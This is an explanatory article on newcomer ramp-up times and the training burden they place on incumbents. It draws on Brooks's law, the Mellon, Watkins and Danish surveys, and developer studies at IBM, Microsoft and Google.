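# How long new hires take to become productive, and what they cost the colleagues who train them

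## Why hiring can lower a team's output at first

Newcomers, people who have recently joined a team and cannot yet produce as much as its established members, spend weeks or months learning the job. They learn much of it from those established members, the incumbents, who then have less time for their own work. A team that hires can therefore produce less for a while than if it had hired nobody. Organizational psychologists study how newcomers settle in, labour economists study what their training costs a firm, and software engineers have argued since the 1970s over whether adding people speeds up a project. The problem is greatest for small teams that want to grow quickly, such as AI safety research groups, because training one person takes up a large share of the team's total working time.

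### The first weeks of one hire

A hypothetical software developer joins a team of four. The details of her first weeks come mostly from *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, 2010), a study based on interviews with 18 developers and team leaders on 18 projects at IBM. All but one had joined their project within the previous year, and most were experienced.

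A new programmer cannot change any code until she has a working copy of the team's tools. The IBM newcomers waited one week to two months for theirs. Some needed a purchase approved or access rights, and others struggled with installation instructions that were badly out of date. Until the tools work, she can read documents and attend meetings, where newcomers tended only to listen.

Then she gets a small bug to fix. She knows how to program, but she doesn't know why this code behaves as it does, and probably nobody has written down the reason. A colleague explains what to change, how to test it and which tools the test needs. Later she takes a question about the overall design to the wrong colleague, an expert in the programming language. One of the IBM developers estimated that this mistake wastes an hour, and the colleague loses that hour too.

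A new hire's first weeks can bring repeated interruptions for colleagues. One mentor at IBM went through every button in the product with the newcomers and then showed them the source code. Another came by to answer questions and often stayed to work through the whole solution. In *Onboarding*, Gregory, Strode and colleagues (2020) studied a 15-person software team at a British university. Its leader pairs each newcomer with the same full-time member for two to three weeks, and team members sometimes wear headphones to signal that they want to concentrate.

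Newcomers do contribute during this period. The university team gives them minor bugs, partly to keep the full-time developers on their planned work, and one developer at IBM delivered a fix at the end of his first day. But the team still gets less done if a colleague spends an afternoon helping with a fix that the colleague could have made alone in an hour.

### Three costs of adding a person

The team of four now pays five people but gets less than five people's work. Part of the gap arises because the newcomer produces less than an incumbent in the same role would. Another part is the time incumbents spend training her. The rest comes from coordination, since five people have more to tell one another than four and more chances to interfere with one another's work.

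The shortfall and the training time shrink to nothing as she learns, but the extra coordination lasts as long as the team stays at five. The discussion below is mainly about the first two, because they determine how far output falls after a hire and how soon it recovers.

Existing team members notice the time they spend training newcomers, even where nobody records it. The literature review *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024) reports that senior developers have said mentoring affects their productivity. In interviews for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), developers asked employers to acknowledge mentoring as part of the mentor's job. A manager who plans as though mentors still work full time on the project overestimates the time they have for it from the day the newcomer arrives.

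### Brooks's law

The best-known account of these costs is Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers that came out late and cost several times the estimate. He blamed much of this kind of trouble on managers' use of the man-month, one person's work for one month, as a planning unit. Cost is the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but Brooks argued that progress can be measured this way only if workers can divide the task among themselves and have no need to communicate, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton.

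In most software work, workers need to communicate, and the second chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* divides the added burden of communication into training and what Brooks called intercommunication. Each worker has to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work, so training grows in proportion to the number of workers. Intercommunication can grow faster. If everyone has to coordinate separately with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person has n − 1 colleagues and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Adding a fifth person to a team of four increases the headcount by a quarter and the number of pairs by two thirds, from six to ten.

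That count is an upper limit, reached only if every pair has to coordinate. A newcomer whose work touches that of two colleagues adds two working links, not four. Each existing team member's burden also rises more slowly than the total, from three colleagues to four.

In an example from Brooks, three people have a job that should take 12 man-months, or four calendar months, but the first quarter takes two months instead of one. If only that quarter was underestimated, nine man-months of work remain with two months to go. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the three experienced people spends the next month training them, and the team completes two man-months of work that month instead of three. That leaves at least seven man-months of work for five trained people to do in the last month, so the team misses its deadline.

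Brooks concluded that the product arrives just as late as if the manager had added nobody, but training time alone does not explain that result. After training, five people would need 1.4 months for the remaining seven man-months of work. They would finish about 4.4 months after the start, while the original three would have needed five months. The two finish dates would match only if dividing the job up again among five people and testing the result for longer took another three man-months. Brooks named both of these tasks but did not estimate the time for either. Training alone reduces the team's output by one man-month, which the larger team makes up within about two weeks of the end of training.

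Brooks calculated that, as far as training time goes, the manager could still meet the deadline by adding four people instead of two. This works only if one experienced person can train all four, an assumption that matters a good deal for small teams. If they needed two trainers, one experienced person would be left doing the original work, and eight man-months would remain for seven people to do in a month. Brooks wrote that training effort grows with the number of workers, but in his example the trainer's share of it does not.

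Brooks admitted he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he summed up the argument as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", now known as Brooks's law. He based it on his own experience and conversations with other managers, and later researchers have tested it with simulations and project records. Steve McConnell, a writer on software engineering, objected in 1999, in a passage that the blog post *Adding Manpower* reproduces, that the law holds only if training takes more work than the new staff eventually contribute. He pointed out that managers of chaotic projects often believe they are three weeks from the end when they are six months from it, and six months may be long enough for new people to become useful. A team with no fixed deadline has even longer, so although its output falls at first, it can benefit from the new hires' work later.

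In his *Notes and References*, Brooks reports two other managers' estimates about staffing over longer periods. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought that a large project could sustain a 30 percent increase in staff per year, and that faster growth would strain its informal structure. F. J. Corbatò of MIT expected a long project to lose and replace 20 percent of its people each year. At that rate, a team of five has to train one newcomer a year to stay at five. A team may therefore always be spending some time on training, even though each newcomer needs it only temporarily.

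### What a newcomer has to learn

Much of what new hires need to learn is known only to their colleagues, so those colleagues have to train them.

General skill, such as programming or statistics, is useful to many employers, and newcomers bring most of it. In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon (2008) observed eight recent graduates at Microsoft for 85 hours and found that they could already program and write design specifications. The developers whom Dagenais and colleagues interviewed had little difficulty even with technologies that were new to them. Only one said he needed a course, and another submitted a bug fix in his first week in a programming language he had never used before.

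They had much more trouble with knowledge specific to the organization, such as how the product behaves when it runs, why an earlier developer built a feature in an odd way, and which tests a change has to pass. A colleague told one IBM newcomer that the bug he was working on was intentional, because the feature had to comply with a standard. He could not have worked that out from general skill alone. Some of the IBM newcomers reconstructed the reasons behind old code from records of past bugs and their fixes, provided that someone had written more than "Bug Fixed". The blog post *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) therefore goes a little too far in saying that newcomers can get project-specific information only from people already on the project.

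Much of this knowledge is specific to one team. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) cites earlier research in which even developers who came from elsewhere in the same firm could take more than six months to settle into a new team.

Newcomers also have to build relationships with colleagues, partly for practical reasons. The IBM developers wanted to know how senior each colleague was, which components each was responsible for and what each knew best, so that they could decide whom to ask and whom to trust. One attended many design meetings early on, before he knew enough to have questions. By the time he had questions, the people who could have answered them had moved to another project. In a later chapter on Microsoft's new developers, published in *Making Software* (2010), edited by Oram and Wilson, Begel and Simon traced many of the developers' problems to poor communication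 skills and social naivety.

### Organizational socialization

Psychologists and management researchers call this process organizational socialization. John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein laid much of the groundwork in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a 1977 working paper that became a book chapter in 1979. They defined socialization as the process by which a person acquires the social knowledge and skills needed for a role in an organization.

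Van Maanen and Schein also described the choices an organization makes, deliberately or not, when it brings in newcomers. It can train them in a group or individually, away from the job or on it, in a set order or as things come up, and on a fixed timetable or an open one. It can give them an experienced colleague as a role model or leave them without one. It can build on who they already are or try to change them. A small technical team usually trains people individually and on the job, if only because it rarely has several newcomers at once. The teaching then falls to colleagues who sit nearby. The university team that Gregory and colleagues studied had no budget for formal courses for its full-time staff, and its newcomers joined the ordinary work from their first day.

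Researchers usually judge a newcomer's progress by three signs. Role clarity means understanding what others expect. Task mastery means having learned the work, feeling confident in it and performing it consistently well. Social acceptance means feeling liked and accepted by the group. Newcomers may understand their role and fit in long before they can do the job well. In *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, Capitano, Mishra and colleagues (2021) asked experienced workers in 35 occupations how long newcomers typically take to reach each stage. They estimated that task mastery takes, on average, over 14 months longer than either of the others.

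In *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) combined 183 studies and found correlations between job performance and three signs that newcomers have settled in: task mastery (0.38), social acceptance (0.35) and role clarity (0.23). Even task mastery accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in performance, so a survey of how settled newcomers feel is a poor substitute for measuring what they produce.

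The same analysis hints at why it is hard to train newcomers without taking up their colleagues' time. Group courses and other formal arrangements correlated only weakly with task mastery (0.10). Support from experienced role models, together with respect for what the newcomer already brings, had a correlation of 0.29. These correlations cannot establish that the support caused the mastery, but the approach with the stronger link is also the one that takes up colleagues' time. Bauer and colleagues did not count that time, as all the outcomes in their model, including satisfaction, performance, well-being and departure, concern the newcomer.

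### Measuring the effect on the team

A hire's effect on a team's output depends on how much the newcomer produces and how much of the incumbents' time they take up. Both can be measured against full productivity, which is the output of a typical incumbent in the same role. A newcomer's relative output is their output as a fraction of full productivity. The training load is the fraction of one incumbent's working time that one newcomer takes up. The net contribution is the relative output minus the training load, and it measures how much one newcomer changes the team's output at a given moment. Ramp-up time is the time from the newcomer's start date to full productivity.

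In Brooks's example, two new people produce nothing for a month while one incumbent trains them both. Each takes up half of the incumbent's time, so each has a net contribution of minus one half, and together they lower the team's output by one person's work. At the end of the month, both immediately become fully productive and need no more help.

New hires improve gradually, and their net contribution can turn positive well before they are fully productive. Someone who does half the work of an experienced colleague and takes up a tenth of such a colleague's time already adds the equivalent of four tenths of an experienced worker to the team. A long ramp-up therefore does not necessarily mean a long fall in output. The length of the fall depends on how quickly new hires improve and how quickly their need for help declines.

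Ramp-up time also depends on how an observer defines full productivity. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, a study of several thousand developers at Microsoft, used the first change a developer submits to the shared code as one milestone. The IBM newcomers considered themselves fully integrated only after they had been through most phases of a development cycle and had made a significant change to the project. The developer who delivered a fix on his first day had reached the Microsoft milestone but was still far from meeting the IBM newcomers' standard.

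## How long newcomers take to reach full productivity across occupations

Published times to full productivity range from four weeks for machine operators to nearly three years for work that requires advanced knowledge. The studies also differ in how they define full productivity and in who supplied the figures. Most figures are managers' estimates, and only a few studies recorded what newcomers produced.

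### The Mellon estimates

The most frequently quoted times to full productivity are eight weeks for clerical staff, 20 weeks for professionals and more than 26 weeks for executives. They come from a 2003 study by Mellon Financial Corporation, an American bank with a human resources consulting business. Rollag, Parise and Cross cited them in *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005), and the handbook *Successful Onboarding* gives them in an endnote as averages, with no sample size or method.

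According to PLANSPONSOR's *External Hires Take Longer To Catch-On*, a trade-press report on the study, Mellon asked 67 respondents to estimate how long new people take to reach full productivity in eight job categories. It took the median estimate for each category and did not measure output. For people hired from outside, the medians were 26 weeks for executives, 25 for managers, 20 for professionals and four for operatives, such as machine operators.

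The 20 weeks for professionals is therefore the middle of at most 67 guesses about a category broad enough to include both accountants and engineers. PLANSPONSOR mentions no definition of full productivity, so one respondent may have pictured someone who no longer needs help, and another someone who works as fast as anyone on the team. The ranking of the jobs is easier to believe than the number of weeks, because someone who has watched both clerks and executives start work can probably tell which take longer, even if they couldn't tell 20 weeks from 30.

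Mellon's study is also the source of the claim that people who change jobs within a firm get up to speed about twice as fast as outsiders. The claim appears in a note to Rollag and his co-authors' MIT Sloan Management Review article and in The HR Specialist's *It pays to promote from within* (2004). Mellon's medians show a smaller gap. Internal hires took about 40 percent less time than outsiders at each level, with medians of 16 weeks for executives, 14 for managers and 12 for professionals. The claim may come from a different measure, the number of "unproductive days" per new hire, on which internal hires had an advantage of around 50 percent in most categories.

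Mellon calculated unproductive days from both the length and the shape of the learning curve. The shape matters because newcomers who take equally long to reach full productivity can lose different amounts of work. Suppose two newcomers each take 20 weeks. One starts from nothing, improves at a steady rate and loses the equivalent of ten weeks' work. The other reaches 75 percent after five weeks, climbs slowly from there and loses only about five weeks' work. Mellon's respondents thought that nearly half of internal hires reach 75 percent quickly, compared with a fifth of external hires.

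### Watkins's break-even survey

Another popular figure, 6.2 months, comes from Michael Watkins's *The First 90 Days* (2003), a guide for managers starting a new job. It is the average answer from 210 chief executives and company presidents whom Watkins asked how long a typical mid-level manager takes to reach the break-even point, when the manager has contributed as much to the organization as they have taken from it. In a review of the book, Marshall objected that nobody can measure the break-even point and called the figure debatable. A firm would have to put a value on each of the manager's decisions and on all the time colleagues spent helping, and the executives gave only their best guesses.

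Watkins's survey and Mellon's asked about different things, so Watkins's figure of about 27 weeks does not confirm Mellon's 25 weeks for managers from outside. Mellon's respondents estimated when a manager reaches full productivity. Watkins's estimated when a manager's total contributions catch up with total costs, which is better called the payback time. The term break-even point is more useful for the earlier moment when a newcomer's output in a given week first covers the colleagues' time he or she takes up that week. Payback can come before full productivity or, as in Brooks's example, after it.

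Executives' own output is especially hard to isolate. *The CEO Life Cycle*, a study by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, tracked companies' yearly financial performance over the complete tenures of 747 chief executives. But a company's results in a new chief executive's first year depend heavily on the predecessor's decisions.

### Estimates from Danish firms

A much larger and more careful survey produced much longer times. Beginning in November 2020, Caplin, Lee and colleagues invited 15,000 private Danish firms with at least five employees to take part, and 2,747 gave complete answers (*How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, 2022). About half of such Danish firms have fewer than ten employees, so the person who answered often managed both the work and the hiring.

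Each respondent named the most common occupation at the firm and estimated how many years a new hire aged 35 or older with no relevant experience would need there to reach "maximal productivity". This is the level beyond which more time in the job brings no substantial gain. The average answer was 2.2 years. Jobs that require a high level of knowledge, a category in Denmark's official classification, took longest at 2.9 years. Management took 2.3 years, office and customer service work 1.8, and unskilled manual work 1.5. For one firm in ten, the answer was five years or more.

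The survey's figures for simpler jobs are too high. Respondents first said whether one year would be enough, and every yes was recorded as one year, according to the questionnaire in Caplin and colleagues' online appendix. Nearly half said yes. A job that takes eight weeks to learn was therefore recorded the same way as one that takes eleven months, so the survey can't be used to dispute Mellon's figure of eight weeks for clerical staff.

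Occupation groups account for only about 6 percent of the variation in firms' answers about how long newcomers take to reach maximal productivity, and adding industry raises that to about 7 percent. Two firms hiring for the same kind of job can differ far more than the averages for professionals and clerks do. Part of the variation is presumably because respondents disagree about what maximal productivity means, but firms also differ in how much of their work is specific to them.

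Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Caplin and colleagues cite an older result from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey, in which more than 80 percent of employees said people need no more than a year to become fully qualified for their jobs. Being qualified is a lower standard than having nothing substantial left to learn, and employees may judge their own jobs differently than their managers do.

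### How much experience helps

The 2.9-year average for high-knowledge jobs is for complete beginners in the occupation. Most teams try to hire people who have done similar work, and the Danish respondents also estimated how long those people need. Across all jobs, one or two years of relevant experience elsewhere cut the average from 2.2 years to 1.6, and three or four years cut it to 1.0. Further experience made little difference, with an average of 0.8 years for people with five to nine years of experience and 0.7 for those with ten or more.

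Prior experience shortened the time to full productivity most in the jobs that take longest to learn. In jobs where a beginner needed five years or more (5.9 on average), someone with three or four years of experience needed 2.7, so each year spent elsewhere replaced almost a year at the firm. Even someone with at least ten years of experience needed 1.1 years, presumably to learn what is specific to the firm, which the IBM newcomers also found hardest.

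In jobs that a beginner can learn within a year, people with ten or more years of experience still needed half a year on average. Caplin and colleagues take this to mean that relevant experience is a poor substitute for time at the firm. But few firms can have meant six months, because respondents could enter only whole numbers, which limited their answers for these jobs to zero or one year. An average of 0.5 means that about half of the firms thought an experienced hire would need no time and the other half thought one would need as long as a beginner.

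### How far below full productivity newcomers start

A three-year ramp-up would be alarming if newcomers produced little for most of it. Caplin and colleagues used the wages firms said they would pay to estimate how far newcomers fall short of full productivity. They assumed that productivity grows by a constant percentage each year until it reaches its maximum, and that pay and output, each measured as a share of its own maximum, balance out over the expected length of the job. They then chose the growth rate that best fit the starting wages.

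The rate came to 12.0 percent a year in jobs that take one year to master and 7.6 percent in jobs that take five or more. If R is the growth rate and T the ramp-up time in years, relative output after t years is

p = e^(−R(T − t)).

In the middle group of jobs, where beginners take three or four years to reach full productivity, R is 0.101 and T averages 3.2. A beginner's relative output is therefore about 0.72 on arrival and 0.80 a year later, a gain of about 11 percent. The same calculation gives a starting level of about 0.89 in one-year jobs and 0.64 in the slowest ones. On these estimates, people in jobs with long ramp-ups are already useful when they start, and they spend most of the ramp-up improving slowly.

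The starting productivity levels are probably too high. The model assumes a constant growth rate, so it cannot represent a newcomer who does almost nothing for the first month, perhaps because they lack working tools, and then improves fast. It also requires a figure for how far starting pay exceeds starting output, which Caplin and colleagues could not determine from the survey. They chose 7 percent, the smallest value that fitted the answers. Any larger value would mean lower starting output and faster growth afterwards.

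These numbers are hard to check. Respondents' answers matched government records well on wages and reasonably well on the most common occupation at each firm, but no register records when an employee stopped improving. Payroll data can't show this either, because in the slowest jobs the typical firm would pay someone with five to nine years of experience the full wage from the first day, even though it expected that person to need another 1.6 years to reach full productivity.

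### Studies that measured output

To study individual output, economists have had to find jobs where they can count it. Caplin and colleagues list earlier studies of teachers, patent workers, physicians, call-centre staff, stadium vendors and professional chess players. Several of these jobs are skilled, but in all of them an observer can tell one person's results from another's. That is much harder when a team designs or investigates something together, so there is less direct evidence about the kind of work where newcomers probably take longest to become fully productive.

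In manual work, measured productivity rises quickly and soon levels off. Weiss studied newly hired production workers who learned informally on the job. Their productivity rose a great deal in the first few months, then more and more slowly, with no noticeable improvement after six months. The Danish survey would have recorded these workers as needing a year to reach full productivity.

Kathryn Shaw and Edward Lazear found a similar pattern in *Tenure and Output* (2008), which uses work records for windshield installers at an American auto-glass company. Output rose steeply over an installer's first eight months. It also rose faster than pay early on, consistent with the Danish finding that much of a newcomer's progress doesn't show up in wages. But an installer usually works alone on a standard task and can see at once whether the glass fits, while a newcomer to a research team may wait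 months to find out whether an idea was any good.

### Why a learning curve can mislead

The simplest way to draw a learning curve is to compare the average output of people who have been in a job for a month, six months, a year and so on. Each average covers a different group of people, so if weak performers tend to leave early, the curve rises even when no individual improves.

Average output can rise with time in the job even if no newcomer learns anything, because the less productive ones may leave. In a group of ten newcomers, for example, five might produce as much as a typical incumbent and five might produce 60 percent as much, for an average of 80 percent. If four of the weaker five leave during the first year, their departures alone raise the group's average by 13 percentage points, to 93 percent.

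Caplin and colleagues estimated from Danish registers that about 42 percent of unskilled manual workers leave within their first year at a firm, as do about 27 percent of people in high-knowledge jobs. The rates fall steadily after that, to between 5 and 8 percent for people who have stayed ten years or more. The researchers suggest the high first-year rates may partly reflect screening, as firms and workers discover they are a poor match.

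Researchers can remove most of this distortion by following the same individuals and measuring how much each one improves. But they can observe long learning curves only for people who stay, and those people may be unusual. Shaw and Lazear found that installers who stayed longer had higher output and learned faster early on. For the same reason, a manager who bases expectations on the people still in the office is likely to expect too much of the next hire. However, if the best newcomers are quickly promoted or leave for better offers, the average for those who remain will understate how fast people learn.

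At the Danish rates, about half of the people who join a firm in a high-knowledge job leave within three years, which is roughly how long a beginner would need to reach maximum productivity.

### What socialization research adds

Psychologists have studied far more newcomers than economists have, mostly by asking them in questionnaires how well they are settling in. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) combined 70 studies to test a model in which newcomers' search for information and the employer's methods of bringing them in lead to three signs of adjustment: role clarity, task mastery and social acceptance. These then lead to performance, satisfaction and staying in the job. The data generally fitted the model, but many of the links were weak. Seeking information correlated at 0.14 to 0.17 with the three signs of adjustment, and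 social acceptance correlated at 0.21 with performance.

A larger 2024 analysis by Bauer and colleagues found somewhat stronger correlations. Information seeking correlated at 0.19 to 0.25 with the same three signs, and the correlation between acceptance and performance rose from 0.21 to 0.35. Undermining by colleagues or managers had some of the strongest correlations with adjustment, at −0.39 to −0.50, although few studies had looked at it.

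The psychologists found little or no relationship between full-time work experience and how well newcomers adjusted, whereas the Danish managers thought that experience shortens ramp-up considerably. However, the managers were asked about relevant experience, while the psychologists mostly counted years of any kind of work. An experienced newcomer can also feel as lost in a new office as an inexperienced one and still produce more. The psychologists also found a correlation of only −0.10 between task mastery and leaving, so newcomers who struggle with the work are only slightly more likely to leave. This suggests that early exits distort many learning curves less than in the example of the ten newcomers.

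These correlations don't show how many weeks newcomers take to become fully productive, because they compare newcomers with one another rather than with established employees. Two firms could show the same correlation between task mastery and performance even if every newcomer reached full productivity in a month at one and in two years at the other. Researchers in this field mostly measure adjustment and what predicts it, and seldom measure how long people take to reach full output.

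Studies that repeatedly question the same newcomers come closer, because they can at least show how newcomers change. Bauer and colleagues describe one by van der Werff and Buckley (2017), which tracked how far newcomers relied on their co-workers and spoke openly to them. Both increased in bursts followed by plateaus. These are measures of trust, and output may develop differently. But if skill grows in the same way, a manager who checks on a newcomer during a plateau could conclude too early that the person has stopped improving.

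### Comparing the estimates

| Occupation | Measure | Method | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives from outside the firm | Full productivity | Median estimate, Mellon survey | 4 weeks |
| Clerical staff from outside | Full productivity | Estimate, Mellon survey | 8 weeks |
| Professionals from outside | Full productivity | Median estimate, Mellon survey | 20 weeks |
| Executives from outside | Full productivity | Median estimate, Mellon survey | 26 weeks |
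| Mid-level managers | Total contribution equals total cost | Average estimate, Watkins's survey | 6.2 months |
| Production workers | No further noticeable improvement | Productivity of new hires | About 6 months |
| Windshield installers | End of the steepest gains | Company output records | 8 months |
| Unskilled manual workers, no relevant experience | No substantial gain from more time | Average estimate, Danish firms (minimum answer one year) | 1.5 years |
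| High-knowledge jobs, no relevant experience | No substantial gain from more time | Average estimate, Danish firms (minimum answer one year) | 2.9 years |
| All Danish jobs, ten or more years' relevant experience | Same productivity as a fully trained beginner | Average estimate, Danish firms | 0.7 years |

The estimates differ most for skilled work. Mellon's respondents said 20 weeks, while the Danish firms said 2.9 years, more than seven times as long. Prior experience explains some of the gap. Mellon's respondents were presumably thinking of the people their firms usually hire, many of whom had done similar work before. In the Danish survey, ten years of relevant experience cut the average ramp-up across all jobs by about two thirds. The same cut would reduce 2.9 years to about one year, still more than twice Mellon's figure.

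The definition of full productivity could easily account for the rest. Newcomers improve slowly towards the end, so a small change in the standard greatly changes how long they appear to take. At the growth rate that Caplin and colleagues estimated for jobs that take three or four years to learn, a newcomer at 90 percent of maximal productivity still has about a year to go. A manager who regards 90 percent as good enough will therefore report a ramp-up about a year shorter for the same person than a manager who waits for 100 percent.

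## How long software developers take

Software developers leave a dated record of almost every change they make, so researchers can track newcomers' output without relying on managers' memories. The ramp-up time they find depends on what they measure. A developer may deliver a first fix within days and complete as many tasks a month as anyone else after half a year, but need three years or more to master the hardest parts of the system.

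The main studies describe work before AI coding tools became standard. One appeared in 2010, another uses Microsoft's records from 2009 to early 2014, and a third, from Google, includes a comparison from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. When people wrote all the code themselves, the amount they submitted was some indication of how much of the system they understood. That link is weaker when a tool can write the code, so the studies' times for early milestones may be out of date.

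### Routine tasks and the hardest work

Outsourcing and offshoring brought many new developers into existing software projects at once, and managers wanted to know when the newcomers would be fully productive. Zhou and Mockus (*Developer fluency*, 2010) studied ten projects to find out. They interviewed project members and analysed change records, which log who changed which code and when.

The simplest measure was the number of tasks a developer completed each month. In three small and medium-sized projects, this number rose for about six or seven months after a developer joined and then levelled off. In a large project, it took up to 12 months to level off.

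Newcomers usually start with easy tasks, so a plain count of completed tasks can hide their later improvement. Zhou and Mockus therefore adjusted their measure for difficulty. Suppose a developer completes ten tasks a month both one year and three years after starting, but each of the later tasks would take a typical developer one and a half times as long. The later ten then count as 15 of the earlier kind, so the developer's output has grown by half. After the adjustment, productivity did not level off at any point in the three years that the researchers measured.

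They also considered how central a task was, meaning how much it mattered to the project. A mistake in a component that all the others depend on can stop the whole product from working, while a wrong label on a settings page annoys a few users. Developers needed at least three years to become fluent in the central, difficult tasks, and possibly longer, because they were still improving when the measurements ended.

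The three-year figure partly reflects how managers assign work. A developer might be able to handle a central component after 18 months, but the change records would not show it until someone gave her that work. Also, only developers who stayed for three years have three years of records, and they may have learned faster than those who left.

Managers on these projects trusted developers to mentor others, and to do work that was critical to customers, at around five years' experience. They did not think developers with two years' experience were ready to mentor, although in a small project such a developer's monthly task count would have levelled off more than a year earlier. A mentor has to explain why the design is the way it is and what a change in one place will break elsewhere. People learn that from the central, difficult tasks, which developers with two years' experience had not yet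 mastered.

A growing team can therefore run short of mentors even when it has plenty of productive developers. If a team of four hires four more people over two years and nobody leaves, those managers would have let only the original four train the next newcomer.

These results also help explain why estimates of ramp-up time for skilled work differ so much. Two managers who watched the same developer could say six or seven months if they were thinking of routine tasks, or three years if they were thinking of the hardest ones. The shorter time is not far from Mellon's 20 weeks for professionals, and the longer one is close to the Danish firms' 2.9 years for beginners in high-knowledge jobs.

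How much the difference matters to a team depends on how much of its work only fully fluent members can do. If that share is h and stays the same as the team grows, N fluent members can do that work for a team of N/h people. That leaves room for N/h − N newcomers who do only routine work. Four fluent developers could support 16 such newcomers if a fifth of the work requires fluency, four if half does, and only one if four fifths does.

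Any newcomers beyond that number would run out of work they could do alone. The number is approximate, because newcomers can often do part of a hard task slowly and with help, and because the calculation leaves out training time. But a team that does mostly difficult work still gets much less from a hire's first productive year than a team with a long list of small bugs.

### Catching up at Microsoft

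Ayushi Rastogi and colleagues used far more data for *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (2015), which analysed the work of several thousand developers in eight of Microsoft's product groups, including Windows, Office, Bing and Azure. New hires made up 14 to 49 percent of the developers, depending on the group.

The researchers counted check-ins, which are changes that a developer submits to the shared code. They included only check-ins to the main version or to a version ready to ship, which excluded test changes. For each group, they calculated how many check-ins the median existing employee made in a given period, and how many lines and files that employee changed. Then they measured how long new hires took to reach each median.

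New hires caught up first on the number of check-ins, then on lines changed and last on files changed. This order makes sense because a developer who knows the procedure can submit many small changes, but needs some understanding of how files fit together to change several at once. In both the Microsoft study and *Developer fluency*, newcomers matched their colleagues on the amount of activity well before they matched them on broader or harder work.

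The researchers hid their units of time for confidentiality, so readers can't convert the results to weeks or months. They give each group's median ramp-up time as a percentage of the longest one, the slowest group's time for files changed. The median new hire reached the standard for check-ins in 32 to 45 percent of that time. That would be roughly four to five and a half months if the longest time was 12 months, or eight to eleven months if it was 24.

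| Measure | Median ramp-up time in the eight groups, as a share of the longest | Extra time for experienced hires, compared with entry level | Correlation with time to first check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ins | 32–45% | About 5% | −0.22 to +0.13 |
| Lines changed | 45–81% | 13% (middle level), 6% (senior) | −0.39 to +0.10 |
| Files changed | 68–100% | 22% (both levels) | −0.52 to 0.00 |

The groups differed much less on check-ins than on lines or files. A company that tracked only check-ins would not see that newcomers took far longer to work across the code in some groups than in others.

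The standard was modest, since half of the existing employees fall below the median by definition. Rastogi and colleagues also counted people who had transferred from elsewhere in Microsoft as existing employees, although they had to learn a new project too. If recent transfers submitted less code than their colleagues, including them lowered the standard for new hires.

#### The first check-in

Many software teams celebrate a newcomer's first check-in, which shows that the tools work and that the newcomer knows how to submit a change. In all eight groups, the median new hire made a first check-in in 4 to 10 percent of the longest time anyone took. The slowest quarter of new hires took at least 43 percent of the longest time in one group, compared with at least 14 percent in the group whose slowest quarter was fastest. A manager who plans around the median will therefore badly underestimate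 how long some newcomers take.

In most groups, the time new hires took to make their first check-in was only weakly correlated with the further time they needed to reach the median. The researchers give the range of correlations as −0.39 to +0.10, but the values in their table range from −0.52 to +0.13. Most were negative, so people who checked in later tended, if anything, to need slightly less time afterwards, perhaps because they had been reading code and asking questions before their first check-in.

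The correlations cover only the period after the first check-in, so they cannot show who reached the median sooner after being hired. Suppose one developer makes a first check-in after two weeks and needs 20 more to reach the median, while another takes six weeks and then needs 18. The second developer ramps up faster after the first check-in but reaches the median in week 24, while the other reaches it in week 22.

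#### Experienced hires were no faster

The Danish managers thought that three or four years of relevant experience would cut ramp-up time by more than half. At Microsoft, however, experienced hires were slightly slower than entry-level hires on every measure. Middle-level hires had one to three years of experience or a higher qualification such as a doctorate, and senior hires had more than three years of experience. Both groups took about 20 percent longer than entry-level hires to make their first check-in, and a little longer to catch up on lines and files.

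Experienced hires may have been doing work other than writing code. All levels had to reach the same median for their product group, and a senior developer who spends a week on a design or on reviewing colleagues' code checks in less code that week. Some entry-level hires also had a head start, because the researchers counted former interns who took permanent jobs as new hires. In a 2017 paper, also titled *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, the same researchers found that former interns outperformed other new hires at first, and that this advantage later shrank but did not disappear.

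The result is therefore weak evidence that experience doesn't help. It is better evidence that a manager who pays extra for a senior developer will not necessarily get more code in the early months.

#### What 411 developers reported

The researchers also surveyed 1,189 developers who had worked at Microsoft for six to 13 months, and 411 responded. Of these, 267 said missing documentation lengthened the time to a first check-in, and 63 reported no effect or did not know. Another 75 said it shortened the time, which is hard to believe and suggests that some of them misread the question. Developers also blamed delays on access permissions, old code and code that depended on other people's work.

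In the records, experienced hires were no faster to ramp up, although most groups thought that already knowing the programming languages and tools helped. This is possibly because they knew the wrong tools. Companies used different systems even for storing code, so a developer who came from IBM had to learn Microsoft's.

Some developers wrote in their comments that the most helpful colleagues were those who had recently ramped up themselves. The managers whom Zhou and Mockus studied would have been reluctant to use such people as mentors. Both views may be right about different kinds of help. Someone who joined nine months ago remembers which permissions to request and which instructions are out of date, but may not know why the central components work as they do. A team could reasonably have a recent hire answer a newcomer's early questions and its most experienced people answer the later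 ones.

### How Google tested its measures

Counts of code are useful only if they track something that people would recognise as ramping up. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (Green, Jaspan and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Google tested whether they do. The company wanted to know whether changes to its training programmes shortened ramp-up, so it needed a measure it could calculate for thousands of people.

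According to DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, a newsletter article about the work, the researchers started with logs of engineers' activity in their software tools and narrowed a list of possible measures to three. They also surveyed new engineers on how ramped up they felt on 17 important engineering tasks. More than 3,000 developers answered, so the researchers could compare the measures with the ratings.

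Two of the three measures held up: the time a developer spent actively coding per line of code, and the number of lines submitted, both normalized. As developers spent longer at Google, they coded faster, submitted more lines and rated themselves as more ramped up.

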